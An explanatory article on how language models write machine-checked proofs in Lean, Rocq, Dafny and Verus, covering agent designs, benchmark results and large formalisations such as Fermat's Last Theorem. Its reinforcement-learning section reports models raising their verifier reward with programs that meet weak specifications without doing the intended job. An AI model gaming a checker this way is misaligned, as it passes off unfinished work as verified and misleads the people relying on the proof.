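# Language models in formal verification and theorem proving: uses, limits and the dispute over them

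## What is a machine-checked proof?

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program or hardware design meets a precise written requirement, called a specification, for every input the proof covers. The proofs are long and consist mostly of routine detail, so people write them in a proof assistant, which is software that checks every step. The best-known proof assistants are Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) and Isabelle. Mathematicians also use them for theorems unrelated to programs. For decades only a small number of specialists could write these proofs, and most of the software industry considered the method too expensive. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now write such proofs too.

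### A program, a statement and a proof

Take a function that doubles a whole number. A programmer who wants to know whether the result is always even would normally test it, by running it on 0, 1, 7 and 1,000, say, and looking at the answers. All four come out even. That settles the matter for those four inputs, but there are infinitely many whole numbers, and no amount of testing gets through them. A proof covers them all at once. In Lean, which Leonardo de Moura started at Microsoft Research according to Lean's own history in 2013, the whole exercise takes a few lines:

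```
-- the program
def double (n : Nat) : Nat := n + n

-- the formal statement
theorem double_even (n : Nat) : ∃ k, double n = 2 * k := by
  -- the proof
  exists n
  unfold double
  omega
```

The program, double, takes a natural number n and returns n + n. The formal statement is the theorem's claim written in the proof assistant's language. Here the claim is that for every natural number n there is some k such that double n equals 2 times k, which means that double n is even. This statement serves as the program's specification, and a person can read it without reading the proof.

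Everything after the word `by` is the proof. Each line is a tactic, a command that tells the proof assistant how to carry out one or more proof steps. The line `exists n` supplies n as the required k, which leaves double n = 2 * n to prove. Then `unfold double` replaces the function's name with its definition, giving n + n = 2 * n. Finally, `omega`, an automatic procedure for simple arithmetic, proves this equation.

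A different proof of the same statement would establish the same result. A programmer could also rewrite the function as 2 * n and keep the statement, but would then need to adjust the proof. The statement may be weaker than its author intended, since a function that always returned 0 would also satisfy it.

### What the kernel checks

Tactics make proofs easier to write, but what Lean ultimately checks is a proof object (technically, a "proof term"), a complete record of the argument in a much more basic language. The Lean Language Reference's *Elaboration and Compilation* describes how Lean gets from tactics to a proof object. Lean first parses the text, then translates the result into a small core language, running the tactics and filling in whatever the author left implicit. Finally, the kernel, a small part of the proof assistant, checks the proof object and accepts or rejects it. For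 the doubling theorem, the proof object essentially pairs the number n with a derivation of n + n = 2 * n. The `omega` tactic produces this derivation, which would be tedious to write by hand.

The kernel's test is a type check, much like the one that stops a programmer from passing text to a function that expects a number. In Lean, a statement is a type, and a proof of it is a value of that type. LambdaClass' *The hitchhiker's guide to reading Lean 4 theorems* illustrates this with implication. A proof that P implies Q is a function that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q. If a second function turns any proof of Q into a proof of R, then a function that applies the first and then the second is a proof that P implies R. Checking that proof means checking that the first function's output has the type the second expects.

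The software that searches for a proof can therefore be arbitrarily complicated or buggy. Lean's manual explains that each tactic has to produce a term for the kernel to check, so a bug in a tactic cannot make a false theorem pass. Rocq's manual describes the same division of labour, known as the de Bruijn criterion. Isabelle achieves the same result by having its kernel perform every inference itself as the proof runs. As the online guide *What is the kernel?* explains, a small kernel also lets outsiders write their own checker and run exported Lean proofs through it, though this takes more than an afternoon.

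Like a tactic, a language model can propose a proof, but the proof must still pass the kernel's check. If a model tries to prove the doubling theorem using n + 1 as the k, the remaining equation, n + n = 2 * (n + 1), is false, so `omega` fails and Lean reports an error. If the model cites a lemma that does not exist, Lean fails to find the name and also reports an error. Most invented steps fail like this, before there is a complete proof object for the kernel to check. If a faulty tactic did produce an invalid proof object, the kernel would reject it unless the kernel itself had a flaw. The author's reputation and the confidence of the prose do not affect the result, because neither is part of the proof object.

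### Axioms, sorry and Mathlib

The kernel establishes that a theorem follows from the definitions, earlier theorems and axioms available to it. An axiom is a statement accepted without proof. Lean has three standard ones: one treats two statements as equal if each implies the other, one allows a choice of an element from anything non-empty, and one governs how Lean identifies related objects with each other. These three are harmless, but users can declare further axioms, and Lean cannot check that the additions are consistent. The Lean Language Reference's *Axioms* gives an example in which a user declares a falsehood as an axiom and then proves 2 = 5 in a single line. The kernel correctly accepts that proof, because anything follows from a falsehood.

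The most common dubious axiom is the one behind `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. `sorry` lets unfinished work compile with a warning, and authors use it constantly. They state the lemmas they expect to need, put `sorry` under each, check that the main theorem follows, and then go back to fill the gaps. Kyle Miller explained in a thread in the Lean community's Zulip Chat Archive (2024) that `sorry` invokes an axiom that can prove anything, and that it means "unfinished" only by convention.

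A theorem can contain no `sorry` itself and still depend on a lemma that does. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* warns that the editor still shows blue check marks beside such a theorem. The command `#print axioms` lists every axiom the theorem depends on, directly or through other theorems, including the one behind `sorry`.

Most serious Lean proofs build on Mathlib, a large, human-reviewed library that supplies definitions of standard mathematical concepts and theorems about them. An author who needs a known fact about prime numbers can cite it from Mathlib instead of proving it again. The kernel has checked Mathlib's proofs like any others, so citing one adds no gap to the argument. But the result then depends on Mathlib's definitions matching what mathematicians mean by the same words, which human reviewers have to judge because the kernel cannot.

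### Tools that pass the proof to a solver

Dafny and Verus belong to another family. Dafny is a programming language with specifications built in, and Verus adds them to Rust, a language for low-level systems software. In both, the programmer annotates the code and an automatic solver looks for the proof. The doubling function in Verus might read:

```
fn double(x: i8) -> (y: i8)
    requires -64 <= x < 64,
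    ensures y == 2 * x,
{
    x + x
}
```

The `requires` line states what a caller must guarantee, and the `ensures` line states what the function guarantees in return. The code contains no written proof, but it does include a restriction that the Lean version did not need. The type `i8` is an 8-bit integer, which holds only values from −128 to 127, whereas Lean's natural numbers have no upper limit. The Verus guide works through a function that begins with this same addition. Verus rejects it without the restriction, because doubling 100 gives 200, which is too large for an `i8`.

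To reach that verdict, the tool converts the code and its annotations into logical formulas called verification conditions. If these are true, the code meets its specification. Here the condition is roughly that for every x from −64 to 63, x + x fits in 8 bits and equals 2x. The tool then passes the formulas to an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, a program that automatically decides questions about arithmetic, arrays and the like. The solver looks for values that would make the condition false. If it can show that none exist, the function passes. Verus generally uses a solver named Z3. Dafny can use it too, after translating the program into an intermediate language called Boogie (Nezamabadi, Myreen and Tan, 2025, *Verified VCG and Verified Compiler for Dafny*).

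Loops take more work to verify because the programmer has to supply a loop invariant, a fact that holds on every pass through the loop. One of the Dafny programs that Nezamabadi and colleagues use searches an array for a key, element by element, and returns −1 if the key is absent. Its invariant is that none of the elements examined so far equals the key. When the solver gets stuck on something harder, the user adds intermediate assertions. According to the Verus guide, solvers usually cannot carry out a proof by induction unaided, so the user has to lay out its structure.

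Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, a 2025 post from a company that specialises in formal methods, describes the choice between the families as a trade-off. Restricting the logic makes reasoning easy enough to automate that Amazon runs a solver a billion times a day as part of its cloud storage security controls. Proof assistants can express almost any mathematics, including Fermat's Last Theorem, but the user has to find the argument and spell it out in painstaking detail. The post quotes the computer scientist Nick Benton, who wrote in 2006 that he had rarely felt "as stupid and frustrated" as in his first weeks with Coq.

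The families also differ in their trusted base, which is everything that must be correct for a verification result to hold but is not itself proved. For a theorem in Lean, this is mainly the kernel, the logic it implements and the axioms in use. *Type Checking in Lean 4* notes that a claim about how a compiled program behaves also depends on the compiler.

Dafny has a larger trusted base. It includes the translation to Boogie, the generation of verification conditions, the solver and the compiler, and no small kernel rechecks the result. Gladshtein and Leino stress in *Formalization of a Realistic Verification-Condition Generator for an Intermediate Verification Language* that nobody can trust such a verifier unless the conditions it generates are sound. Nezamabadi and colleagues point out that Dafny's standard verifier and compiler both lack correctness proofs and that earlier researchers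 found soundness bugs in each. For a subset of the language, they supply replacements that are proved correct.

Verus is in a similar position. In *VerusBelt*, Hance, Elbeheiry and colleagues (2026) gave the first soundness proof for a significant part of its type system, but did not attempt to verify the tool's implementation. Verus also has a counterpart to `sorry`, the command `assume`, which lets a user "prove" that 2 + 2 = 5.

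### The price of verifying seL4

seL4, an operating-system kernel, is the standard measure of how much work verification used to take. ("Kernel" has a different sense here, meaning the part of an operating system that runs with full control of the hardware.) Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, proved in Isabelle that the kernel's C code always behaves as an abstract specification prescribes. The abstract specification describes what each system call does, a more detailed one adds the data structures and algorithms, and the C code is the last layer. The team proved that each layer conforms to the one above.

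The seL4 kernel has 8,700 lines of C. Its proof has about 200,000 lines of Isabelle and took about 20 person-years, 9 on tools and libraries and 11 on seL4 itself. Designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, calculates that this is 23 lines of proof and half a person-day for every line of code.

Even so, the proof did not cover all of seL4's code. According to *Proof Statistics*, a page from Trustworthy Systems, the group behind seL4, the verified portion is 7,500 lines and the rest is code that runs at start-up. Klein and colleagues also assumed that the compiler, the assembly code and the hardware were correct.

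Most of the labour went into invariants, facts about the kernel's data that every operation has to preserve. The team proved more than 150 of them, which took 80% of the effort in the first and more laborious stage of the proof. The invariants also made the kernel harder to change. One new feature altered less than 5% of the code but interfered with many existing invariants, and repairing the proof took about a person-year. Verifying the C code exposed 144 defects, in addition to 16 found earlier through testing and use. Klein and colleagues thought a similar kernel would need only about 6 person-years of proof the next time, which is still far more work than most software projects would accept.

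### Finding a proof and checking one

Very little of that effort went into checking the proof. Isabelle did that automatically, by going through steps that people had already chosen, and it can repeat the check for anyone who has the files. People spent those years finding the proof, which meant working out which invariants hold, discovering that some did not, and choosing the order in which to prove them. At each point in such a search there are a great many possible next steps and no general recipe for picking a good one.

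Language models suit this arrangement unusually well. They produce plausible attempts quickly and cheaply, but many are wrong. In most kinds of work a person has to catch the errors, which can take as long as doing the job from scratch. Here the proof checker catches them. A wrong attempt uses some computing time and returns an error message, and a model that fails 99 times and succeeds once has still produced a proof. For this reason Kleppmann, who expects AI to make formal verification mainstream, counts proof-writing among the best applications of language models.

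This advantage applies only to the proofs, because Lean cannot check whether a definition captures what the original paper meant. Galois had Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, formalise an old research paper in Lean, and the agent proved many of the theorems with light guidance. It also made occasional conceptual mistakes that triggered no error, and correcting them took so long that the project was probably slower than working by hand. More than 60% of the Lean code consisted of definitions.

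## How does a language model write a proof that a checker accepts?

A language model writes a proof as it writes any other text, by predicting what comes next, and its first attempt at a difficult proof usually fails. Accepted proofs come from a loop in which a program runs each attempt through the proof assistant, returns the result to the model and asks for another. Since about 2020, researchers have built several versions of this loop, which differ mainly in how much the model writes between checks and whether the model or a fixed program decides what to do after a failure.

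### A proof that gets stuck

Suppose the task is to prove that reversing a list twice gives back the original list. A natural first attempt in Lean is:

```
def rev {α : Type} : List α → List α
  | [] => []
  | x :: xs => rev xs ++ [x]

theorem rev_rev {α : Type} (l : List α) : rev (rev l) = l := by
  induction l with
  | nil => rfl
  | cons x xs ih => simp [rev, ih]
```

The function returns an empty list unchanged. Given a list with first element x and remainder xs, it reverses xs and adds x to the end using `++`, which joins two lists. The proof uses induction. It shows that the claim holds for the empty list, then that if it holds for xs, it also holds for x followed by xs. The assumption that it holds for xs is the induction hypothesis, `ih`. The tactic `simp` simplifies the goal using the facts in brackets.

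Lean accepts the empty case. In the other case it reports an unsolved goal:

```
ih : rev (rev xs) = xs
⊢ rev (rev xs ++ [x]) = x :: xs
```

The line after `⊢` is what remains to prove. It is true, but the hypothesis does not apply because it is about `rev (rev xs)`, and here `++ [x]` comes between the two reversals. The proof needs a fact about reversing joined lists.

CSCI H343 Data Structures' *Discovering and Generalizing Lemmas* (2025), a page of university course notes, works through the same obstacle in another proof language. The first step is to write down the equation that would unblock the proof, which is that `rev (rev xs ++ [x])` equals `[x] ++ rev (rev xs)`. The inner reversal plays no part in this, so any list can take its place. Nor is there anything special about a list with one element, so `[x]` can become any list ys. What remains is a simple and general lemma:

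```
theorem rev_append {α : Type} (xs ys : List α) :
    rev (xs ++ ys) = rev ys ++ rev xs := by
  induction xs with
  | nil => simp [rev]
  | cons x xs ih => simp [rev, ih]
```

With this lemma placed above the theorem, the repair takes one extra name in the last line of the original proof:

```
  | cons x xs ih => simp [rev, rev_append, ih]
```

Now `simp` turns the stuck goal into `rev [x] ++ rev (rev xs) = x :: xs`. Applying the hypothesis makes the left side `x :: xs` too, and Lean accepts the proof.

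People get stuck at the same point. In *reverse_reverse definition*, Ada Weird (2025) asked other Lean users for help with this exercise, and one of them supplied the lemma. But the newcomer's first version of the function did not reverse the rest of the list, so the theorem was false and no lemma could have made it provable. An unsolved goal looks much the same whether a fact is missing or the statement is false, and automatic provers also have trouble telling the two apart.

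### From single tactics to coding agents

The earliest systems built a proof one tactic at a time. Yao (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, traces the approach to OpenAI's GPT-f, which worked in the proof language Metamath before other researchers brought the method to Lean. The model sees the current goal and suggests several possible next tactics. A search program tries them in the proof assistant, keeps a tree of the resulting goals, and backtracks from dead ends. The proof assistant checks each tactic immediately, but as Tu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Agentic Verification of Software Systems*, a valid tactic can leave a goal that is just as hard, or harder. The search therefore also needs some estimate of progress.

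Other systems had the model write the whole proof at once, then repaired it if it failed. *ProofCoder* (Afonso, Lynce and colleagues, 2026) describes how Baldur did this for Isabelle in 2023. When a proof failed, a second model received it with the error message and wrote a correction. PALM, a similar system for Rocq, applied fixed repair rules instead. A study by PALM's developers found that models often got the structure of a proof right but made basic mistakes, such as citing lemmas that did not exist. *RAIN* (2026), which presents a more recent Rocq agent, also lists rewriting in the wrong direction and leaving a branch unfinished among the reasons proofs are rejected.

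Retrieval makes a model less likely to invent lemma names. Before the model writes a step, the system searches a library for lemmas relevant to the current goal and adds them to the model's input. If the example above had used Lean's own `List.reverse`, a search would have found the existing lemma `List.reverse_append`. Choosing what to retrieve is hard, since Mathlib alone had more than two million lines by 2025. Tu and colleagues note that on one problem from a C program, PALM's method would have supplied hundreds of facts about integer arithmetic, most of them useless. Rango, which picks lemmas by similarity of wording, missed the relevant ones. Tu and colleagues' own agent, AutoRocq, lets the model decide what to retrieve. The model can search Rocq for every lemma of a given form, such as those that bound an absolute value.

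Longer proofs need a plan. The model sketches one as human authors do, with `sorry` standing in for the proof of each intermediate lemma. It then tries to prove the lemmas separately, splitting any it can't prove into smaller ones. Systems such as Hilbert and LEAP work this way. Splitting a proof may not make it easier, because one lemma can be as hard as the original theorem while the others are trivial.

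In all these designs a fixed program mostly decides when to search the library, split a goal or go back. With a coding agent, the model makes those decisions. The agent has a folder of files and a set of commands, and works on a proof much as it would on a program. Galois' 2025 post describes the usual cycle with Claude Code: write a version, run Lean's build, read the errors, think about the cause, and edit. The post's author, who was formalising a 2009 paper on concurrent programs, had first installed models trained to prove Lean theorems, but none helped. They could only attempt one theorem at a time, and most of the author's trouble came from earlier choices, such as a data type that made a needed theorem false. Claude Code could rewrite the whole development around a different type, though it needed close supervision and a second try.

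The author managed the project and wrote almost no Lean. Claude Code wrote a plan from the paper and worked through it in stages, stating theorems first and proving them later. After 2,535 lines, they had covered about half the plan. The agent often tried repeatedly to fix one error without success, especially after changes to a core definition. Conceptual mistakes were rarer but cost the project a lot of time. They lasted because the agent wrote them into comments and later relied on those comments. Halfway through, the author added a tool that let the agent inspect the proof state and test small pieces of code, after which its proofs became noticeably better.

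The models have improved a great deal since. Yao gave GPT-5.4 a search tool for Mathlib and up to 50 model calls per task, and it produced verified code for 95% of 423 specifications without expert guidance. But these were separate benchmark tasks, without the interconnected earlier decisions that caused trouble in the Galois project.

### Training with the checker as judge

A proof checker can also help to train the model. In reinforcement learning, the model writes proofs and is rewarded for those the checker accepts. Training then adjusts the model to make similar output more likely, and the cycle repeats. Nobody has to grade the attempts or supply a correct proof, but the process needs a very large number of statements to prove.

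The best-known example is Google DeepMind's AlphaProof. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) describes how it works. Its central network has 3 billion parameters, far fewer than a leading chatbot. The network takes the current goal in Lean and produces a list of tactics to try, along with an estimate of how much work remains. A tree search uses the tactics and the estimate to look for a proof, much as DeepMind's AlphaZero searched for moves in chess and Go.

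AlphaProof's network first learned from about 300 billion tokens (word fragments) of code and mathematical text, and then from about 300,000 examples of human proof steps in Mathlib. The main stage of training required far more problems than people had written in Lean, so the team had a language model translate about 1 million ordinary problems into roughly 80 million formal ones. Even a mistranslated problem was useful, because it was still a definite claim and AlphaProof was told at random to prove or disprove each one. AlphaProof lost one point for each tactic it used, which favoured short proofs. When a proof split into subgoals, only the longest branch counted towards this penalty.

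This stage took about 80,000 TPU-days, or 4,000 of Google's AI chips running for 20 days. For the hardest problems, the system also generated many variants of the target, some simpler and some more general, and trained on those before returning to the original. On two benchmarks this solved 15 percentage points more problems than a search using 12 TPU-hours per problem, but it took hundreds of TPU-days per problem. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems, including the hardest in the competition. Together with the geometry system AlphaGeometry 2, it reached the score of a silver medallist after days of computation.

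Open models soon used the same method. Tan (2026) reports in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* that Goedel-Prover, developed by researchers at Princeton and elsewhere, generated as many as 25,600 candidate proofs for its hardest problems. Its successor, Goedel-Prover-V2, also learned to correct its own failed proofs.

Training of this kind rewards whatever the checker accepts, which is not always what the trainer wanted. Tan trained open models to write verified programs in Dafny, and the average reward for passing the verifier rose from 2.2% to 58.1%. Some of the gain came from programs that satisfied a weak specification without doing the intended job, like the doubling function that always returns 0. Tan then removed the weak tasks and let the models see the verifier's errors over several turns. The pass rate on the remaining tasks rose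 from 9.7% to 31.1%, a smaller but more meaningful gain.

### What replaced specialised provers

By late 2026, the strongest published results came mostly from general-purpose models with access to a proof assistant. *LAMP* (2026) gives some reasons why specialised models fell behind. They were trained heavily on competition mathematics and on a fixed copy of Mathlib, so they can fail when a lemma is renamed, and it is unclear how well they handle unfamiliar subjects.

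The Goedel systems show the change quite clearly. In *Goedel-Code-Prover*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 8 billion parameters to prove programs correct, and it solved 130 of the 189 tasks in the Verina benchmark. In *MAESTRO*, Li, Shui and colleagues (2026) later ran ordinary coding agents on the same benchmark, using four general models. With each model, the agents solved all 189 tasks, and they had to write the programs as well as the proofs. Goedel-Architect, a newer Goedel system, runs on the general-purpose model DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Its contribution is a method of planning a proof as a blueprint of lemmas and revising the blueprint.

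General models still benefit a great deal from the checker's feedback. In *MathAdv* (2026), GPT-5.4 had only modest success at writing Lean proofs, despite its broad knowledge of mathematics. On the same problems, specialised training with reinforcement learning raised one version of DeepSeek-Prover from 1.25% to 11.25%, and adding a tree search raised it to 16.56%. The 95% result in Yao's experiment also came from GPT-5.4. The two sets of problems are too different for a direct comparison, but the results fit the view that a capable general model needs the checker's feedback more than it needs special training.

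### How program proofs differ from competition problems

A competition problem is short and uses concepts that Mathlib already contains, and the internet has many worked solutions to similar problems. Proofs about programs have none of these advantages. Li, Yang and colleagues observe that almost nobody explains in ordinary language why a particular program meets its specification, so a model has few examples of how to break such a proof into steps. Each project also defines its own functions and data structures, so no library has lemmas about them. For example, Lean's library already contained the theorem about joined lists, but not for the function `rev` defined above.

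The system scores each proposed split before spending effort on it. The score is zero unless Lean confirms that the smaller lemmas imply the original goal and each lemma passes a batch of random tests. If both conditions hold, the score depends on how much simpler the lemmas are than the goal, measured by the number of logical and program operations in each. In one example, a goal with 18 operations splits into lemmas with 7 and 8. The score is based on roughly the larger of the two, which gives a little under 1 − 8/18 (about 0.56). A split that leaves one lemma as complicated as the original scores about zero. Counting operations is a crude measure of difficulty, but it is quick enough to compute that it can be used both in training and during the search. The finished proofs were still long, averaging 130 to 167 lines depending on the benchmark.

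Loops add a further difficulty because the proof has to show that each pass preserves the loop invariant. Such goals often concern every element of an array before and after a change to memory, and they include a long list of conditions about integer limits and memory addresses. In the C programs that Tu and colleagues used, a tool named Frama-C generates these goals from the annotated code, in a form that looks nothing like what a mathematician would write.

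A proof can also stop working when the program changes, even if the program still does exactly the same thing. Suppose a programmer speeds up `rev` by carrying the reversed part along in a second list, as Lean's own version does. The theorem is still true as stated, but both proofs above fail because they depend on how the old definition unfolds. *How Stable Are LLM-Generated Proofs Under Program Refactoring?* (2026) tests this systematically by making changes that provably preserve a program's behaviour, such as inverting a condition or moving code into a helper function, and rerunning the old proof. The proofs it inspected depended on implementation details in several different ways, and different edits broke them.

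A new proof may take little work if a model can write it. *Automated Testing and Repair for Verified Compilers Generated by a Coding Agent* (2026) describes a system, ACDC, in which a coding agent repairs bugs in a compiler and then updates the correctness proofs that the repair affects. Updating proofs automatically could matter more in practice than writing the first proof quickly, given how long people took to repair seL4's proof after one new feature. However, ACDC's results cover compilers that an agent had generated, not a large system that people had maintained for years.

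### ProofCoder and AutoRocq

AutoRocq and ProofCoder both prove goals from C programs in Rocq, and comparing them suggests which parts of an agent matter. AutoRocq, from the National University of Singapore, can search for lemmas when it needs them, and it keeps the unfinished proof as a tree so that the model can track which branches remain open. It also learns from errors as it goes. One successful proof took less than three minutes and 59 tactic attempts, 48 of which failed.

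ProofCoder, which researchers in Portugal and Italy released in November 2026, gives the model more freedom. The model can inspect the goal at any earlier point, query Rocq, read the source file, and edit the proof. An edit can keep the first n lines and replace everything after them. Before each action, the model writes a short note on what the current goal requires and why the last attempt failed. Afonso and colleagues call this continuous reasoning.

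A loop that goes through an array illustrates the difference. The invariant is that every element before position i is a valid 32-bit integer, and the goal is to show the same for any position up to and including i. ProofCoder first applied the invariant directly. Rocq then required a proof that the position was strictly less than i, but the available fact was only that it was at most i. The model identified the problem in a note and split the proof into two cases. For a position before i, the invariant was enough. For position i itself, the needed fact was already available under the name of a definition, but the definition used "less than 2,147,483,648" where the goal used "at most 2,147,483,647". These mean the same thing for integers, so the model unfolded the definition and finished the proof with an arithmetic tactic.

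AutoRocq had found the same two cases and looked up the definition, but it never unfolded it. It used up its budget rewriting expressions for memory addresses.

For a fair comparison, Afonso and colleagues ran both systems with the same models on 200 goals from C programs and 80 from Linux kernel code. They also removed parts of ProofCoder to see what would happen. With the model GPT-6 Sol, the results were:

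| System | C program goals proved (of 200) | Linux goals proved (of 80) | Average cost per C program goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoRocq | 94 | 38 | $0.177 |
| ProofCoder, writing whole proofs | 120 | 48 | $0.084 |
| ProofCoder without notes between actions | 113 | 43 | $0.130 |
| ProofCoder restarting after each failed attempt | 81 | 24 | $0.192 |

Keeping the good part of a failed proof made the largest difference by far. When ProofCoder had to start again after every failure, it did worse than AutoRocq. The notes had a smaller effect on success and a larger one on efficiency. In the version that writes one tactic at a time, removing them made the agent go back about five times as often on the C program goals. Earlier systems had divided over whether to write single tactics or whole proofs, but here the choice mattered very little, and the two versions never differed by more than three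 goals.

A better model helped about as much as a better design. AutoRocq had solved 70 of the 200 C program goals with the older GPT-4.1. The newer model added 24, and ProofCoder's design added another 26, mostly from loop invariants. In more than half of the cases that only ProofCoder solved, AutoRocq had tried the same key steps but failed to finish the proof. Nobody knows how many of the 280 goals can be proved at all, so a success rate of 60% may be closer to the maximum possible than it appears.

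### Maestro

The proofs in that experiment were short, averaging about 11 tactics for the C programs. Maestro, an October 2026 system from Amazon and two American universities, is meant for proofs with dozens of lemmas, where the mistake may be far from where the proof gets stuck. It runs several agents on a shared set of Lean files. Some try to prove individual lemmas, some split a lemma into smaller ones, and others look for a different approach. An agent that fails has to report what it tried, what fact seems to be missing, and whether the lemma seems false. If the lemma seems false, the agent includes a counterexample that it has checked in Lean.

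A coordinating agent reads all the reports and can change any part of the plan. It might retry a lemma with a hint, add a fact that several branches need, or throw out a whole branch. In one task, which was to find a counterexample to Hilbert's fourteenth problem, most lemmas depended on an early choice of curve. The coordinator traced two failures back to that choice and picked a simpler curve. It discarded 22 lemmas, including 19 that had already been proved, kept 6, and added 11. The proof was complete 1.4 hours later.

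Li, Shui and colleagues tested whether the coordinator was responsible for the gains by building a version that could only split lemmas and prove the pieces. On 100 advanced algebra problems, this version proved 76 with Claude Fable 5 and 72 with GPT-5.6 Sol, while a plain coding agent proved 77 and 70. The full system proved 91 and 84, and with each model it also showed that six of the remaining statements were false. On its own, splitting a proof into smaller goals, as many earlier provers did, added almost nothing to a strong coding agent.

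I think this is compatible with ProofCoder's result, even though Maestro's developers criticise other systems for repairing only the lemma that failed. ProofCoder's local repair and Maestro's revised plan both keep the work that is still useful and discard what depended on the mistake. The mistake is usually near the step that failed in an 11-line proof, but may be further away in a proof with dozens of lemmas.

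The same reports can expose errors in programs. When the task includes writing code, a checked counterexample triggers a repair of the code. Two models wrote the textbook version of a standard network-flow algorithm, and it passed every test devised by Maestro's reviewing agent, but some of the proof goals were unprovable. An agent traced the problem to a network that listed the same connection twice, which the specification treated differently from the textbook. Using Claude Opus 5, the system repaired the code and proved the new version correct.

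Coordination adds relatively few tokens on easy problems. With Fable 5, Maestro used a median of 113,000 output tokens on the algebra problems that a plain agent always solved, compared with 96,000 for the plain agent. Maestro's median rose to 2 million on the algebra problems that it solved and the plain agent never did. The largest gains came on theorems from recent mathematical research. There was little room for improvement on the software tasks because plain agents had already solved nearly all of them.

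## What has this achieved in mathematics?

When a model writes a Lean proof, it may be formalising an argument that mathematicians already accept, which means translating it into Lean, or it may be proving something new. Formalising requires filling in every step that the original proof leaves out, and proving a new theorem also requires an idea for the proof. By late 2026 models had done both for some of the most famous problems in mathematics, and a few mathematicians had begun using them to check their own papers.

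### Fermat's Last Theorem

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995, more than 350 years after Fermat stated it. An earlier version had a serious gap, which came to light two months into checking. Wiles took about a year to close it, with help from his former student Richard Taylor. In 2024 Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London started a community project to formalise the theorem in Lean, which people expected to take years.

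In August 2026 Anthropic formalized a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean in 11 days. Dozens of Claude agents wrote about 13 million lines of Lean, more than five times the size of Mathlib. The final proof uses 29,511 intermediate theorems. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, a timeline of the run, reports that these theorems rest on about 533,000 smaller lemmas, and that about 2.5 million of the 13 million lines are automatically generated boilerplate.

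The agents did not have to discover a proof. They followed a 1995 exposition by Darmon, Diamond and Taylor, which simplifies Wiles's argument. The cases n = 3 and n = 4 are much older, so it is enough to rule out prime exponents p of 5 or more. The argument assumes that a solution exists and derives a contradiction:

1. From the solution, construct the Frey curve, y² = x(x − aᵖ)(x + bᵖ).
2. Use a theorem of Barry Mazur to show that the curve's points of order p form a single unit, with no smaller group inside it that the relevant symmetries preserve.
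3. Show, by Wiles's method, that the curve is modular, which means that it corresponds to a function with a great deal of symmetry called a modular form.
4. Apply a theorem of Kenneth Ribet, which says that a modular form of a very restricted kind must then exist. There are none of that kind, so there was no solution.

Each step depends on long research papers that Mathlib did not cover. The agents saved some work by proving the deep theorems of Mazur, Ribet and others only in the special cases the argument needs. Buzzard's own project follows a more modern proof, as he explained in Xena's *FLT* (2026), a blog post congratulating Anthropic. The agents could still use the project's opening steps, and they adapted 106 files from it and another human-led project.

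### How Prove2Me kept the agents together

Several early attempts failed. The agents made some progress, then lost track of each other's work and stopped collaborating effectively. DAPLab, a Columbia University lab, says they also duplicated work. About 7% of the final proof, excluding boilerplate, comes from these attempts.

The run succeeded after Anthropic moved it to Prove2Me, a platform that Tianyi Peng, an Anthropic researcher, had built with collaborators at Columbia. On Prove2Me, every theorem statement has its own entry, with links to the statements its proof relies on. The links never form a loop, so no theorem can depend on itself. Agents can use this graph to see which statements are still unproved and which others depend on them. This mattered because agents tend to forget earlier work during a long run. Each entry also has a description in ordinary language, so an agent can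 search for an existing proof of a result before trying to prove it.

The platform keeps each statement in a separate file from its proof. An agent can then build on a theorem that another agent is still trying to prove, as human authors do with `sorry`, and changing the proof does not affect files that only need the statement. Ullrich (2026), one of Lean's developers, counted 60,475 Lean files in the result. The median file has 63 lines, compared with 186 in Mathlib, and Ullrich thinks the separation of statements from proofs probably explains the difference.

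Building on unproved statements is risky because one may be false, and the agents could waste days on it and on the results that depend on it. Other agents therefore usually checked that a statement was true as written before work on it began, and they caught several false ones early. The agents also corrected one another's plans. On the third day, one agent pointed out that another's proof relied on a false claim about the denominators in certain power series, and the second agent abandoned that approach.

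The agents were worse at judging how long things would take. On the fourth day, one of them noticed that a lemma estimated at a few days' work depended on Ribet's theorem, which the project had estimated at months. On the morning of the fifth day, the shared plan allowed one to three weeks for the rest of Mazur's argument, but the agents finished it that evening.

People wrote no mathematics during the run, and no Lean except the one-line statement of the theorem. They occasionally commented on priorities ("push [the] Mazur [theorem] to be done soon") or offered encouragement. But the agents relied on a great deal of earlier human work, including Mathlib, the 1995 exposition and Prove2Me itself. The run used about six billion output tokens from an internal model roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1. By 9 November, Anthropic's researchers could do the same job in 30 hours, according to Quanta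 Magazine's *Transformation*.

### Other known proofs

Formalising a known proof is most useful when people have struggled to check the original. In 2013, Harald Helfgott announced a proof that every odd number greater than 5 is the sum of three primes. The first version had problems, and the repaired argument grew to more than 500 pages. Quanta Magazine reports that it had been formally verified by 10 November 2026.

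The start-up Axiom Math took on a much larger project, the classification of finite simple groups. The proof fills tens of thousands of pages by many authors, and no single person had fully understood it. Axiom announced a complete formalisation in November and said the process had uncovered 96 minor, correctable errors in 47 published papers. It also formalised the Weil conjectures and a huge online textbook of algebraic geometry. Johan Commelin, who directs the Mathlib Initiative, called the work impressive.

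These results are recent, so earlier failures still deserve some weight. In May 2026 Meta published what it described as formalisations of 26 mathematics textbooks, but they were full of errors. Individuals can now complete smaller projects, though. Anthropic's researchers formalised Vinogradov's theorem in three days using three personal Claude subscriptions. The theorem is an older, weaker version of Helfgott's result that covers only sufficiently large odd numbers.

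### OpenAI's 722 papers

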